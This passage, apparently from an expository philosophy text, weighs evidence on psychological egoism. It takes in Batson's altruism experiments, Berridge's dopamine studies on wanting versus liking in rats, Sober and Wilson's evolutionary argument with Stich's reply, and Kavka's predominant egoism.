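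The evidence for altruism is therefore weaker than it looked in 1991, particularly where it depends on the experiment with Janet. But the escape experiments are still hard for an egoist to explain, and nobody has produced comparable evidence that all helpers ultimately seek their own good.

### Wanting and liking

Evidence from neuroscience also challenges psychological hedonism. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses this as a sign that they like it. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Rats with extra dopamine activity worked harder for sugar without seeming to like it more.

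The philosopher Timothy Schroeder used this research in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) to argue that the brain's reward system, which he thinks is central to desire, does not work by producing pleasure. If he is right, Mill was wrong to think that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. A hedonist can still say that the rats were working for pleasure they expected.

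In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge described a case that is harder to explain this way. They taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had never tasted the salty water while craving salt, so they had no memory of enjoying it that could have led them to expect pleasure.

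This is evidence against hedonism only if human desires work similarly, and a rat's impulse to nibble a lever may have little in common with Pam's decision to enter a building. An egoist who is not a hedonist could accept the finding either way.

### The evolutionary argument

Sober and Wilson think that evolution provides better evidence against egoism than Batson's experiments do. In *Unto Others* (1998), they compare a parent who wants her child to be safe with one who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. The second parent will help her child only if the danger distresses her and she believes that helping will relieve the distress. If either step fails, the child may die. A parent who also wants the child's safety for its own sake has another motive to help if the first fails, so Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection probably favoured parents like her. The argument's main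 weakness is its assumption that the hedonistic parent would be noticeably less reliable. Stich objected in 2007 that evolution could have made the belief that helping brings relief innate and almost impossible to lose, in which case she would protect her child just as dependably. It is also possible that the more reliable kind of parent never appeared, so natural selection could not have favoured her.

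### Predominant egoism

An egoist who finds some of this evidence convincing can retreat to a weaker thesis. Gregory Kavka's predominant egoism, as Shaver describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism, holds that people act unselfishly, but only rarely. When they do, it is usually because the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or because they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. The soldier who throws himself on the grenade does not refute this view, since Kavka allows exceptions.

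Some of Batson's results fit well with Kavka's claim that people rarely act unselfishly. Students who felt empathy for Elaine were willing to take mild shocks for her, but most people would not take clearly painful ones if they could leave. The woman who opened the door for Gintis gave up only a few seconds. But such small kindnesses are very common, so whether people "rarely" act unselfishly depends on whether we count them. If we count only serious sacrifices for strangers, Kavka is probably right, though we would need to know how often people decline a chance to make one.
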